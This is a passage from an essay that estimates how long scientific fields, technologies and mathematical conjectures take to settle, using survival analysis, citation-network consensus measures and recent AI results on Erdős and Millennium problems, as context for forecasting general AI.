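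Superconductivity took a similar time to explain, for different reasons. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. Explaining this requires quantum mechanics, which was still some 15 years away. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that superconductors also expel magnetic fields, which perfect conduction alone does not explain. Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg and Feynman all tried and failed to produce a theory.

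John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity in 1957 with what is now called BCS theory. Electrons repel one another, but an electron moving through a metal also pulls the surrounding positive ions slightly towards it, and these can attract a second electron. At low enough temperatures the electrons form pairs, which move together without resistance. In the simplest version of the theory, the temperature at which this begins is proportional to *e*^(−1/*λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the attraction. This helps explain why so many able people had failed. A standard method in physics is to start with no attraction and then add corrections proportional to *λ*, *λ*² and so on. For this expression every one of those corrections is zero, so a theorist could not find superconductivity this way, however many corrections they added.

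BCS was accepted quickly because it gave numbers that experimenters could check. It predicted that the energy needed to break a pair at absolute zero is about 3.5 times *kT*, where *T* is the temperature at which the metal becomes superconducting and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Measurements for tin and aluminium were close to this value, and theorists soon explained why lead and mercury differed by treating the vibrations of the ions more carefully. In 1961 two teams found that the magnetic flux through a superconducting ring comes in units half as large as single electrons would produce, as expected if electrons pair up.

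A physicist in 1970 would have said that BCS theory, published in 1957, had settled superconductivity. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered a ceramic that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than the theory seemed to allow. Physicists kept 1957 as the end date by restricting the field to "conventional" superconductors, the materials the theory explains. The restriction is reasonable, but they made it only after they knew where the theory failed. A forecaster who used the 1957 date in 1970 would have been measuring the time to a theory of all superconductors, but one who uses it today is measuring the time to a theory of only some of them.

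It is hard to say when genetics reached a settled theory, because researchers answered several central questions in turn. By 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, working with fruit flies, had shown that genes lie in a line along the chromosomes, which explained the patterns of inheritance that Mendel had found. This would have counted as a settled theory if geneticists had only wanted to know how traits pass from parents to offspring. They also wanted to know what a gene is made of, and the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953 gave a convincing answer. Researchers then took until 1966 to work out how a gene specifies a protein.

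Two starting dates, 1866 and 1900, and these three end dates give six durations: 15, 49, 53, 66, 87 and 100 years. McCarthy's hundred years is the longest, and it includes the 34 years before genetics became a field. The choice between 1953 and 1966 as the end date is less obvious, and it depends on which achievement is more like the goal in the field being forecast.

### Unfinished fields and survivor bias

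All ten sciences in the table have a settled theory because the table includes only sciences that do. Generalizing from them to all sciences would be survivor bias, the error of drawing conclusions about a whole group from only the members that passed some selection. Collections of scientific success stories usually have the same problem. Quartz, a news site, lists 20 ideas that scientists first dismissed and later accepted, along with how long the resistance to each lasted, and acknowledges that most rejected ideas turn out to be wrong. Such stories can also exaggerate the resistance. *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus (2017)*, a blog post that checks one such list, finds that leading chemists took a keen interest in Svante Arrhenius's supposedly ridiculed theory of solutions as soon as he sent it to them.

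The table leaves out fields that still have no settled theory, such as turbulence. Osborne Reynolds published his experiments on how smooth flow in a pipe becomes turbulent in 1883, 143 years ago. Physicists already had the equations that govern the motion, and engineers now predict many turbulent flows well enough to build aircraft. But there is still no generally accepted theory that derives the average behavior of turbulent flows from those equations.

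Research into the origin of life is 102 years old counting from Alexander Oparin's 1924 pamphlet, or 73 counting from Stanley Miller's 1953 experiment, which made amino acids from simple gases. Chemists have since made many more of the molecules that life uses, but they still disagree about which came first and where.

High-temperature superconductivity, a third unfinished field, began with the unexplained ceramics of 1986 and is now 40 years old. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how divided the field is. They collected about 180,000 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A large language model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine possible mechanisms. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers, which supported 1.79 on average. Early papers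 mostly favoured the ion vibrations that BCS relies on, but after 1986 magnetic fluctuations and other interactions between electrons became serious competitors.

The figures include superconductors that BCS explains, so they overstate the support for ion vibrations in the disputed materials. In a check on 50 papers, Cheng and colleagues found that the scores changed little when they reworded the instructions, but changed more when they used another model. This is evidence that the method is repeatable, but it does not establish that the scores match what physicists believe. Still, it would be hard to interpret these data as showing agreement. Views have not converged as more papers have been published, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus partly to how hard the materials are to measure and simulate.

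Statisticians call an unfinished field a censored case, meaning that its full duration is unknown but longer than its present age. High-temperature superconductivity will take more than 40 years and turbulence more than 143. Leaving such cases out makes fields look faster than they are. Treating them as if they had finished today does too, but to a lesser degree.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for handling unfinished cases in 1958. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and it works equally well for unfinished fields. For each age at which some field finished, one calculates the share of fields lasting to that age that continued past it. If *n* fields are unfinished just before that age and *d* of them finish at it, this share is 1 − *d*/*n*. One then multiplies the shares together, rather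 than averaging durations.

Suppose six hypothetical fields finish after 25, 45, 60, 75, 100 and 144 years, and four others are still unfinished at ages 70, 120, 150 and 200. The calculation is as follows.

| Age in years | Fields unfinished just before | Share that gets past this age | Estimated share of all fields still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 45 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
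| 60 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 75 | 6 | 5/6 | 58% |
| 100 | 5 | 4/5 | 47% |
| 144 | 3 | 2/3 | 31% |

The number of unfinished fields drops from 8 to 6 between the ages of 60 and 75 because one field finishes at 60 and another leaves the data at 70. The field that leaves counts as unfinished at 25, 45 and 60, but its outcome is unknown, so after that it counts as neither a success nor a failure. Another field leaves the data in the same way at 120.

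The Kaplan-Meier median is 100 years, the age at which the last column first falls to half or below. The median of the six finished fields alone is 67.5 years, about a third lower. Counting the unfinished fields as if they had finished at their present ages gives a median of 87.5 years.

The right comparison for a field that is unfinished after 70 years is with other fields that were also unfinished at that age. In the example, 70% of fields are unfinished at 70 years and 47% at 100, so a field unfinished at 70 has a one in three chance of finishing by 100 (1 − 0.467/0.70). The median total duration for such fields is 144 years, compared with 100 years for a new field. The expected completion date can therefore move later as a field ages without finishing, even when nothing else about the field has changed.

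Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. The usual formula for uncertainty gives a range of about 14% to 79% for the share of fields still unfinished after a century, and even this range is valid only if the ten fields are a random sample.

The method also assumes that fields which drop out early would have finished at about the same rate as the others. This is reasonable for high-temperature superconductivity, which began in 1986 and is censored at 40 years. It's much less reasonable for abandoned fields. In the late nineteenth century, several British physicists tried to explain atoms as vortex rings in the ether, and they gave up after about three decades. Entering their project as a censored case at 30 years treats it as though it might have succeeded later, which was impossible because there is no ether.

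In the real table, the median depends heavily on which unfinished fields are included. Adding turbulence, the origin of life and high-temperature superconductivity to the ten sciences raises it from 49.5 years to 56. With ten more fields that had been stuck for 150 years, the estimated share still unfinished would never fall to half, so there would be no median to report. The three unfinished cases come from a short list of famous ones. Nobody knows how many others there are, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate can correct only for the unfinished fields included in the table.

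Making a list with hindsight also distorts the starting dates. Wegener's 1912 lecture counts as the start of plate tectonics only because continental drift turned out to be right, and Mendel's pea experiments would get little attention if nobody had rediscovered them. Failed projects tend to have no celebrated precursors like these, so historians give them later starting dates. This makes successes look slower relative to failures. Survivor bias has the opposite effect, but there's no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

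### Measuring agreement instead of dating it

Sociologists have tried to make the end dates depend less on judgement by measuring agreement directly. The best-known method comes from Shwed and Bearman's *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010). They reasoned that when researchers disagree about a claim, the papers on it form camps that mostly cite their own side, and that these divisions become less pronounced as agreement grows. If so, one could use citations to tell when a claim became accepted as fact, without asking experts.

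*Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) sets out the procedure's four steps in detail. The analyst first collects every paper that matches a set of search terms, such as words for sunlight combined with words for cancer. The analyst then divides the papers into overlapping periods, whose length depends on the median number of years between a paper and the work it cites. For each period, a program sorts the papers into communities of papers that cite one another heavily. Finally, the analyst calculates the network's modularity, which measures how separate those communities are, and adjusts it for the number of papers.

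Modularity is the share of citations that stay inside a community, minus the share that would do so by chance. With two communities of equal size and activity, half would stay inside by chance. If 18 of 20 citations stay inside, the modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and if 12 do, it is 0.1. Shwed and Bearman treated a fall to a low and steady value as the sign of consensus.

Shwed and Bearman tested this on six claims that scientists now regard as settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, and on two that the public still disputed, a link between mobile phones and cancer and one between vaccines and autism. *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman 2012), their later reply to critics, describes three patterns. In the "spiral" pattern, as in climate research, scientists quickly answer one question and move on to new ones. In the "cyclical" pattern, they keep returning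 to the old question, as smoking researchers did in the 1950s. In the "flat" pattern, they keep answering outside critics who have no real scientific case, as in research on vaccines and autism.

The measure also showed an unexpectedly high level of dispute in the smoking literature of the 1970s. According to the project's grant record on Grantome, this came from scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette. They do not seem to have been disputing whether cigarettes cause cancer, since a safer cigarette is worth developing only if ordinary ones are dangerous. The method may have picked up a split over a different question.

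Comparing the measured dates with the dates of official statements does not show which are better. According to adams and Light, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out before the citation network had settled, whereas the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came out well after the climate network had. Official bodies have their own reasons for speaking early or late, so a hand-made table that used their statements as end dates would be wrong by different amounts in different fields.

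Adams and Light applied the method to 19,430 publications to find when researchers agreed on how the children of same-sex couples fare. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell for about a decade and then stayed low. Since the method does not identify what researchers agreed on, they also read the most-cited papers, which had come to report no differences from other children. They then repeated the analysis on smaller samples closer to the papers cited in court briefs. Every sample showed consensus by the late 1990s, but the smaller and more relevant the sample, the later consensus seemed to arrive. Automated dating therefore depends on the choice of search terms, much as the dates for genetics depend on which events are chosen.

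Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) made the main criticism in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*. Researchers may cite a paper because they think it is wrong, and Bruggeman and his colleagues showed that marking a small proportion of citations as negative was enough to change the communities considerably. They also argued that unless negative citations are separated from the rest, the communities are just specialised subfields. Shwed and Bearman replied that experts would have to decide which citations are negative, and that this would bring back the bias the method was designed to avoid.

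The reply is fair on negative citations, but it does not address the point about subfields, and research on HIV supports the critics there. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed the papers in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008 and found that modularity generally rose, even though hardly any scientist in that period doubted that HIV causes AIDS. Virologists, clinicians and social scientists were presumably reading different papers. Modularity also dropped sharply in the late 1990s, when the journals began to label articles by discipline, a change that would not have affected what scientists believed about the virus. The study linked papers that share references and covered a whole field instead of a single claim, so it does not directly test Shwed and Bearman's procedure, but it suggests that their measure would be an unsafe way to judge when an entire science settled. *Modularity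 maximization considered harmful* adds the more technical warning that programs of this type tend to find communities even in random networks.

Other measures have not produced a clear alternative. McFarland and co-authors used the wording of articles to estimate consensus in eight disciplines and found consistent differences between the natural and social sciences. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* reports that earlier work by the sociologist Stephen Cole found no such differences, and that few researchers have tried to measure disagreement at all. None of these methods can be used for most of the entries in the table. Nineteenth-century physicists did not cite one another regularly enough for the programs to work, and Adams and Light left out everything before 1966 because there were too few papers.

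### What a hand-picked table can support

No systematic dataset appears to record how long scientific fields took to settle. Ju (2020), in *The network structure of scientific revolutions*, notes that large historical records of science are difficult to collect and put in order. The closest thing may be *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (2012), which used citations to follow the birth, growth and death of topics in the American Physical Society's journals between 1945 and 2008. But its method does not distinguish between topics that died because physicists solved them, gave up on them or lost interest as fashions changed.

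The ten cases chosen here are enough to refute a universal claim about how long a science takes to settle. Quantum mechanics went from its first clue to a settled theory in under 30 years, so a century is not a minimum. Turbulence shows that able researchers can have useful applications and the correct equations for well over a century and still lack the theory they want. Both conclusions hold under any reasonable change of dates.

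The table cannot give a base rate, because nobody knows what population its ten sciences represent. Seven of them settled within 60 years, but this does not mean that a new science has a 70% chance of doing so. More than half of the cases come from physics, and all ten are famous enough to appear in general histories. A better estimate would start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the subjects in a university's course catalogue for 1900, and trace what became of every entry.

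## How long technologies and famous open problems took

Researchers in the ten sciences above were all looking for a theory, but general AI would be a machine. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, instead groups it with ambitious technologies that experts consider feasible and that a serious scientific field has set out to build. The report lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years.

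The supplement *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists the dates. It has ten entries, but the one on DNA has two end dates. Counting these separately gives eleven durations, with a median of 75 years and a mean of 78, which match Davidson's figures.

| Case | Start | End | Years | What the end date marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, atomic bomb | 15 | First working device |
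| DNA | 1927, role in heredity unknown | 1957, how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 30 | Theory |
| Antibiotics | 1900, mostly folk remedies | 1962, most of today's classes on sale | 62 | Mature technology |
| Flight | 1900, no controlled powered flight | 1969, Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 | Mature technology |
| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, 3 billion internet users | 70 | Wide use |
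| Particle physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, Standard Model | 75 | Theory |
| Electrification | 1880 | 1960, complete in the US and Britain | 80 | Wide use |
| Chemical elements | 1789, Lavoisier's treatise | 1871, Mendeleev's table | 82 | Theory |
| Genetic engineering | 1927, as for DNA | 2020, routine sequencing and editing | 93 | Mature technology |
| Solar power | 1881, first panel | 2017, 2.6% of the world's electricity | 136 | Wide use |
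| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80% of US power | 148 | Wide use |

Few of these cases fit Davidson's own description of the class. Nobody in 1895 was working towards the Standard Model, and the first buyers of steam engines wanted to drain mines, not to power the United States. In the four cases that end with wide use, the basic machine already existed at the start date, so their median of 108 years is how long the inventions took to spread. A forecaster of general AI wants to know how long the invention itself will take, and the only clear example of that here is the atomic bomb, which took 15 years.

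Some of the dates are also open to question. Davidson counts flight from 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew, but George Cayley had drawn an aircraft with fixed wings and separate propulsion in 1799, and many people had since tried to build one. Measured from Cayley's drawing, the first working aeroplane took 104 years and the jumbo jet 170. The date for the elements is early, because chemists could not properly check Mendeleev's table for gaps until 1913. Using that date gives 124 years instead of 82. The figure of 80% for steam in 1860 looks doubtful too. In the US census of 1870, steam supplied only slightly more than half of the power in manufacturing, so the figure is plausible only if it includes locomotives and steamboats.

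Using 170 years for flight and 124 for the elements raises the median only from 75 to 80 years. This small change is weak evidence that the dates are right, because changing two of eleven numbers can rarely move a median far.

Davidson warned that he had picked his examples because they succeeded. He left out many failed efforts, and in 1956 general AI might have had more in common with those, so he divided his cautious estimate of the chance of success in the first year by three. He thought the bias was slightly offset because researchers would not work for long on a hopeless goal and because most experts think general AI is feasible. The first reason is weak, because alchemists tried to turn lead into gold for more than a thousand years. One of Davidson's reviewers suggested a reference class of very hard ancient ambitions, including immortality and making cheap gold from lead.

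Fusion power and an HIV vaccine are closer to what Davidson had in mind. Physicists have been trying to get useful power from fusion since about 1951. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Neither effort has succeeded, though both had a serious research field and an explicit goal. Adding them to the original list as unfinished cases, using the Kaplan-Meier method, raises the median from 75 years to 80, but nobody has counted how many other unfinished efforts belong on the list.

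Davidson also suggested that fields may succeed less often when they fix a goal in advance than when they explore freely. If so, his list is too optimistic for general AI, because most of the successes on it came from exploration. He called all his arguments from reference classes "fairly weak", although he considered this class the most relevant of the four.

### Invention, first working device and wide use

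People may date a technology's arrival to when somebody first worked out how it could be built, when somebody built one that worked, or when most of its eventual users had it. These dates can be a century apart.

| Technology | Proposal | First working device | Wide use | Years to device | Further years to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1690, Papin's piston and cylinder | 1712, Newcomen's engine | 1870, half of US factory power | 22 | 158 |
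| Powered flight | 1799, Cayley's design | 1903, the Wright brothers | 1958, more people cross the Atlantic by air than by sea | 104 | 55 |
| General-purpose computer | 1837, Babbage's Analytical Engine | 1945, ENIAC | 2000, half of US households | 108 | 55 |
| Nuclear power | 1934, Szilard's patent on a chain reaction | 1951, first electricity from a reactor | 1985, 15% of the world's electricity | 17 | 34 |

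Flight and computing took a century to produce a working device, mainly because they depended on parts that other industries had not yet developed. Aircraft needed a light engine, and computers became practical with electronic switches. Hardly anybody worked on general-purpose computers between Babbage's death in 1871 and the 1930s, so the 108 years that computing took include far fewer years of actual research.

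*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Robert Gross and colleagues, 2018) found that a range of technologies that supply or use energy took from 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread deployment. The longest time is about the same as the shortest of Davidson's four cases of wide use. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in where each study starts and what it counts as widespread. For example, two of Davidson's four cases start with a primitive device from before 1900. The range found by Gross and colleagues also excludes technologies that never reached the market.

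Davidson's milestone for general AI falls between a first working device and wide use. He requires programs that match human ability and cost no more than a human would for the same work. An AI that could do all of that work at a thousand times the cost would be a working device but would not meet the milestone. Cost similarly limited Newcomen's early steam engine, which burned so much fuel that for decades it made sense mainly at coal mines, where fuel was nearly free.

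### Whether the theory or the machine comes first

In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder and a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The air outside then pushed the piston down. The design relied on air pressure, which natural philosophers had established in the mid-seventeenth century. But nobody in Newcomen's time knew how much work an engine could get from a given amount of heat.

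Sadi Carnot found the principle in 1824, 112 years after Newcomen's first engine. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the temperature of the hot steam and *T*c is the temperature of the cold side, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a cold side at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Newcomen's engines achieved less than 1%. James Watt had already cut their fuel use by more than half in the 1760s, by measuring where a model engine wasted steam and condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Engineers could make large improvements without Carnot's theory, but they later used it to design new kinds of engine, as Rudolf Diesel did in the 1890s.

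The Wright brothers also had no explanation of why wings lift, but they had an equation for how much. In the form they used, lift equals *kSV*²*C*, where *S* is the area of the wing, *V* is its speed through the air, *C* depends on its shape and angle, and *k* is a constant. Their 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. They worked out that the accepted value of *k*, 0.005, was about 50% too high. They then built a small wind tunnel and tested some 200 wing shapes to find better values of *C*. Wilhelm Kutta had published a partial mathematical theory of lift in 1902, but the Wrights did not use it. Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory for wings of finite length in 1918, only about 15 years after the Wrights' first powered flight.

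Nuclear energy, by contrast, took about nine years to go from idea to working reactor. Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, before anybody knew of an element that could sustain one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in late 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. If each fission causes *k* further fissions on average, one fission leads to *k*ⁿ after *n* generations, so the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Physicists measured *k* for small trial arrangements of uranium and graphite and calculated how large a full reactor had to be. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was about 1.0006. The designers of the uranium bomb were so confident in their calculations that the US used it on Hiroshima without a full test.

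Even so, these physicists had no settled theory of the force that holds a nucleus together, because that theory came only in the 1970s. They needed to predict what neutrons would do in uranium, and they could do that from measurements.

A likely reason for the difference is that some machines are useful even when they work poorly. An engine that wastes 99% of its heat still pumps water, and a bad glider still glides, so inventors can improve both by trial and error. But a pile of uranium that is slightly too small produces almost no energy, and without a theory nobody would have had a reason to surround it with hundreds of tonnes of graphite.

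### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures avoid some of these problems, because the dates when they were posed and solved are usually clear and people remember many unsolved ones. In 2014, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and in 2020 it updated their status. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the share still unsolved, estimated with the Kaplan-Meier method, closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

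On such a curve, the share of conjectures still open after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/117). About 34% are resolved within 70 years and 45% within a century. By this estimate, the chance that an open conjecture is resolved in the next year (the hazard rate) is ln 2/117, or about 0.6%, whether it was posed yesterday or 300 years ago.

Bergal lists several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the rate look too high. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, so the rate for ordinary ones could be higher. Recently solved conjectures are probably easier to remember, too. The later part of the curve is also based on few cases.

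The Millennium Prize Problems offer a small check, because the Clay Mathematics Institute fixed the list of seven in 2000, before it knew which would be solved. By September 2026 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture, about three years after it was listed. The other six had each been on the list for 26 years, so there was one solution in about 160 problem-years. That is close to 1 in 170, although a single solution could easily have come from a rate several times higher or lower.

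Davidson used the AI Impacts figure for one of his four reference classes. He thought this class had the best data of the four but was the least informative, because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building general AI.

### What AI has done to obscure problems

The half-life describes mathematicians working without much help from AI, which stopped being normal in 2025. The best record of the change concerns the more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom started an online database of their status. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems in the database changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, including some that people had solved years earlier.

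Large language models then sped this up, at first mostly by finding old papers. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases, a model constructed an original proof with little human input. Original proofs were easy to confuse with rediscovered ones. On Christmas Day 2025, two amateurs announced what they believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved on its own, but within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977.

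Counts of solved problems also mean little without the number the AI attempted. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the mathematician Terence Tao described the early results as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The attempts below are among the few with a published total number of problems tried.

| Date | System | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
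| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 67 in several areas | 23 small improvements on the best known result, 36 ties |
| January 2026 | Gemini | 700 Erdős problems | 4 solved (0.6%), plus 9 old solutions found |
| May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems | 9 solved (2.5%) |
| May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 proved (8.9%) |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 68 notable Erdős problems | 2 solved (3%) |
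| October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 | 372 claimed (9.3%), 127 with a machine-checkable proof (3.2%) |

Google DeepMind built the first three systems. AlphaProof Nexus writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and uses the errors to guide its next attempt. The Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) adds that two of the nine Erdős problems had been open for 56 years, and that each of the nine cost a few hundred dollars in computing. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and checking it, later solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones. The success rate applies only to problems already written in formal logic.

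Few people may have tried to solve the problem in the fifty-six years it was open. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions have no wider consequences. An obscure problem can stay open for decades when people have spent only a few days on it in total, and an AI system that can try hundreds of problems with little effort will find the easy ones. AI therefore increased the rate at which people solve neglected problems well before it had much effect on famous ones.

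### What AI has done to notable problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested AI on notable problems separately. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. Each AI had to prove or disprove them in Lean, without human help, on a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. At the historical rate of 1 in 170 a year, mathematicians would need about five years to solve 3% of a set of conjectures. With so few successes, though, Astra's true success rate could be from about 0.4% to 10%. The test may also understate what AI had done by then, because people using AI had already removed some of the easier problems from the database.

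The result was soon out of date. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced on open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page, updated at the end of October, lists many of the 68 problems as solved in that release.

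The totals in the table's last row come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Solving 9.3% of a set of conjectures would take about 16 years at the historical rate, and OpenAI's agents reportedly took weeks. Counting only the 127 problems with Lean proofs reduces the 16 years to about five. Both comparisons are rough, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it chose the 4,000 problems or which ones the model failed to solve. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the release as solutions and progress on 372 problems, so some of the results are only partial. One, for example, narrowed down where a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis could be, without ruling one out.

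The newsletter *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites another group's count that OpenAI's release solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. At a rate of 1 in 170 per year, mathematicians would solve about three of those 500 in a year. The count depends on that group's ranking and on proofs that nobody had yet assessed. According to the newsletter, OpenAI had already withdrawn three manuscripts, none of which had Lean proofs.

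### Which proofs outsiders have checked

By late November 2026 the best-known claims had gone through very different amounts of checking.

| Problem | Open since | Claim | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproved) | 1946 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Nine mathematicians examined the proof |
| Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions (disproved) | 1939 | Levent Alpöge with Claude, July 2026 | Anyone can test the counterexample with algebra software |
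| Navier–Stokes | 1930s | OpenAI, September 2026 | Lean proof, but it differs from the written one |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 2000, as a prize problem | OpenAI, October 2026 | None, since the proof is unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Alpöge with Claude, November 2026 | Several independent machine checks |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | 1930s | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November 2026 | None |

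The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more pairs than that, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the proof, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. Others improved the result within weeks, and four mathematicians used related methods to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. Here AI also helped people solve problems faster themselves.

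Checking a proof in Lean removes most of the risk of a mistaken step, but somebody still has to confirm that the code states the right problem. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, which concerns whether a smooth fluid flow can break down, both as a paper and as Lean code. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the code as a formalization of the proof. According to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. The Yang–Mills claim is weaker still. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

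The Riemann hypothesis has the strongest evidence. It states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and determines how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separately written programs had checked the logic. Two independent tools had confirmed that its theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

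Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reported on 25 November that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the code states the real problem, but the Lean communities had published that check four days earlier. The article also notes that the new Navier–Stokes paper depends on an unreleased numerical certificate.

Even if only the Riemann proof holds up, the constant rate of 1 in 170 no longer describes famous conjectures. At that rate, the chance that any of the six remaining Millennium problems would be solved in a given three months is under 1%. It is too early to estimate a new rate because three months is a short period, the companies do not report their failures, and the problems that AI solves first are probably the ones that suit it best.

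AI may also reduce the effort mathematicians put into open problems. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can. In September, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that using open problems to test AI models could shut down lines of research before they produced new techniques or questions. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter.

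Their concern is partly about what counts as finishing. Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand the proof he released. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it, with help from several AI models, but it still depends on thirteen hypotheses that he takes from the Lean code or leaves unproved. The Riemann hypothesis took 167 years if the goal was a correct proof, but mathematicians are still working on an explanation of why it is true.

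## How fast AI research moves, by papers, citations and ideas

The fast argument begins with the claim that AI research moves faster than research in any earlier field. This could mean that AI researchers publish more papers, stop citing old papers sooner, or replace their ideas more often. A field can do one of these without the others. Its researchers might publish ten times as many papers about the same few ideas, or drop an idea because it went out of fashion, without learning whether it was right. None of the three is the same as *v*, the rate at which a field does the work its goal requires.

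### The number of papers

*The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) covers about 117,000 AI papers that researchers posted between 1993 and 2019 on arXiv, a website for sharing papers before or without peer review. In 2019 researchers posted an average of 3.8 AI papers an hour, 148 times the rate in 1994. About 46,000 people posted their first AI paper there in 2019, more than five an hour.

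Tang and colleagues defined innovation speed as how soon the next paper appears, so a field that doubles its output doubles its speed by definition. The factor of 148 also depends on a low starting point, because physicists had set up arXiv only in 1991 and few AI researchers used it in 1994. Without arXiv, many of the later papers would still have appeared in journals and conference proceedings.

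Tang and colleagues also found that AI papers from 2014 to 2019 received their first citation after an average of only about 0.2 years, a fifth of the time for papers from 2000 to 2007. Part of this drop arises because they downloaded their data in February 2020, so a paper from 2019 could count towards the average only if somebody had cited it within months. Leaving out the papers that had not yet been cited, known as censored cases, makes the average too short.

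Conference papers give a steadier count, because AI researchers have long published their main results at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the true increase was somewhat less than tenfold, but the total still doubled about every three years. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a wider set of 13 conferences and found that growth sped up after 2015. Science as a whole has historically taken roughly 15 years to double its output.

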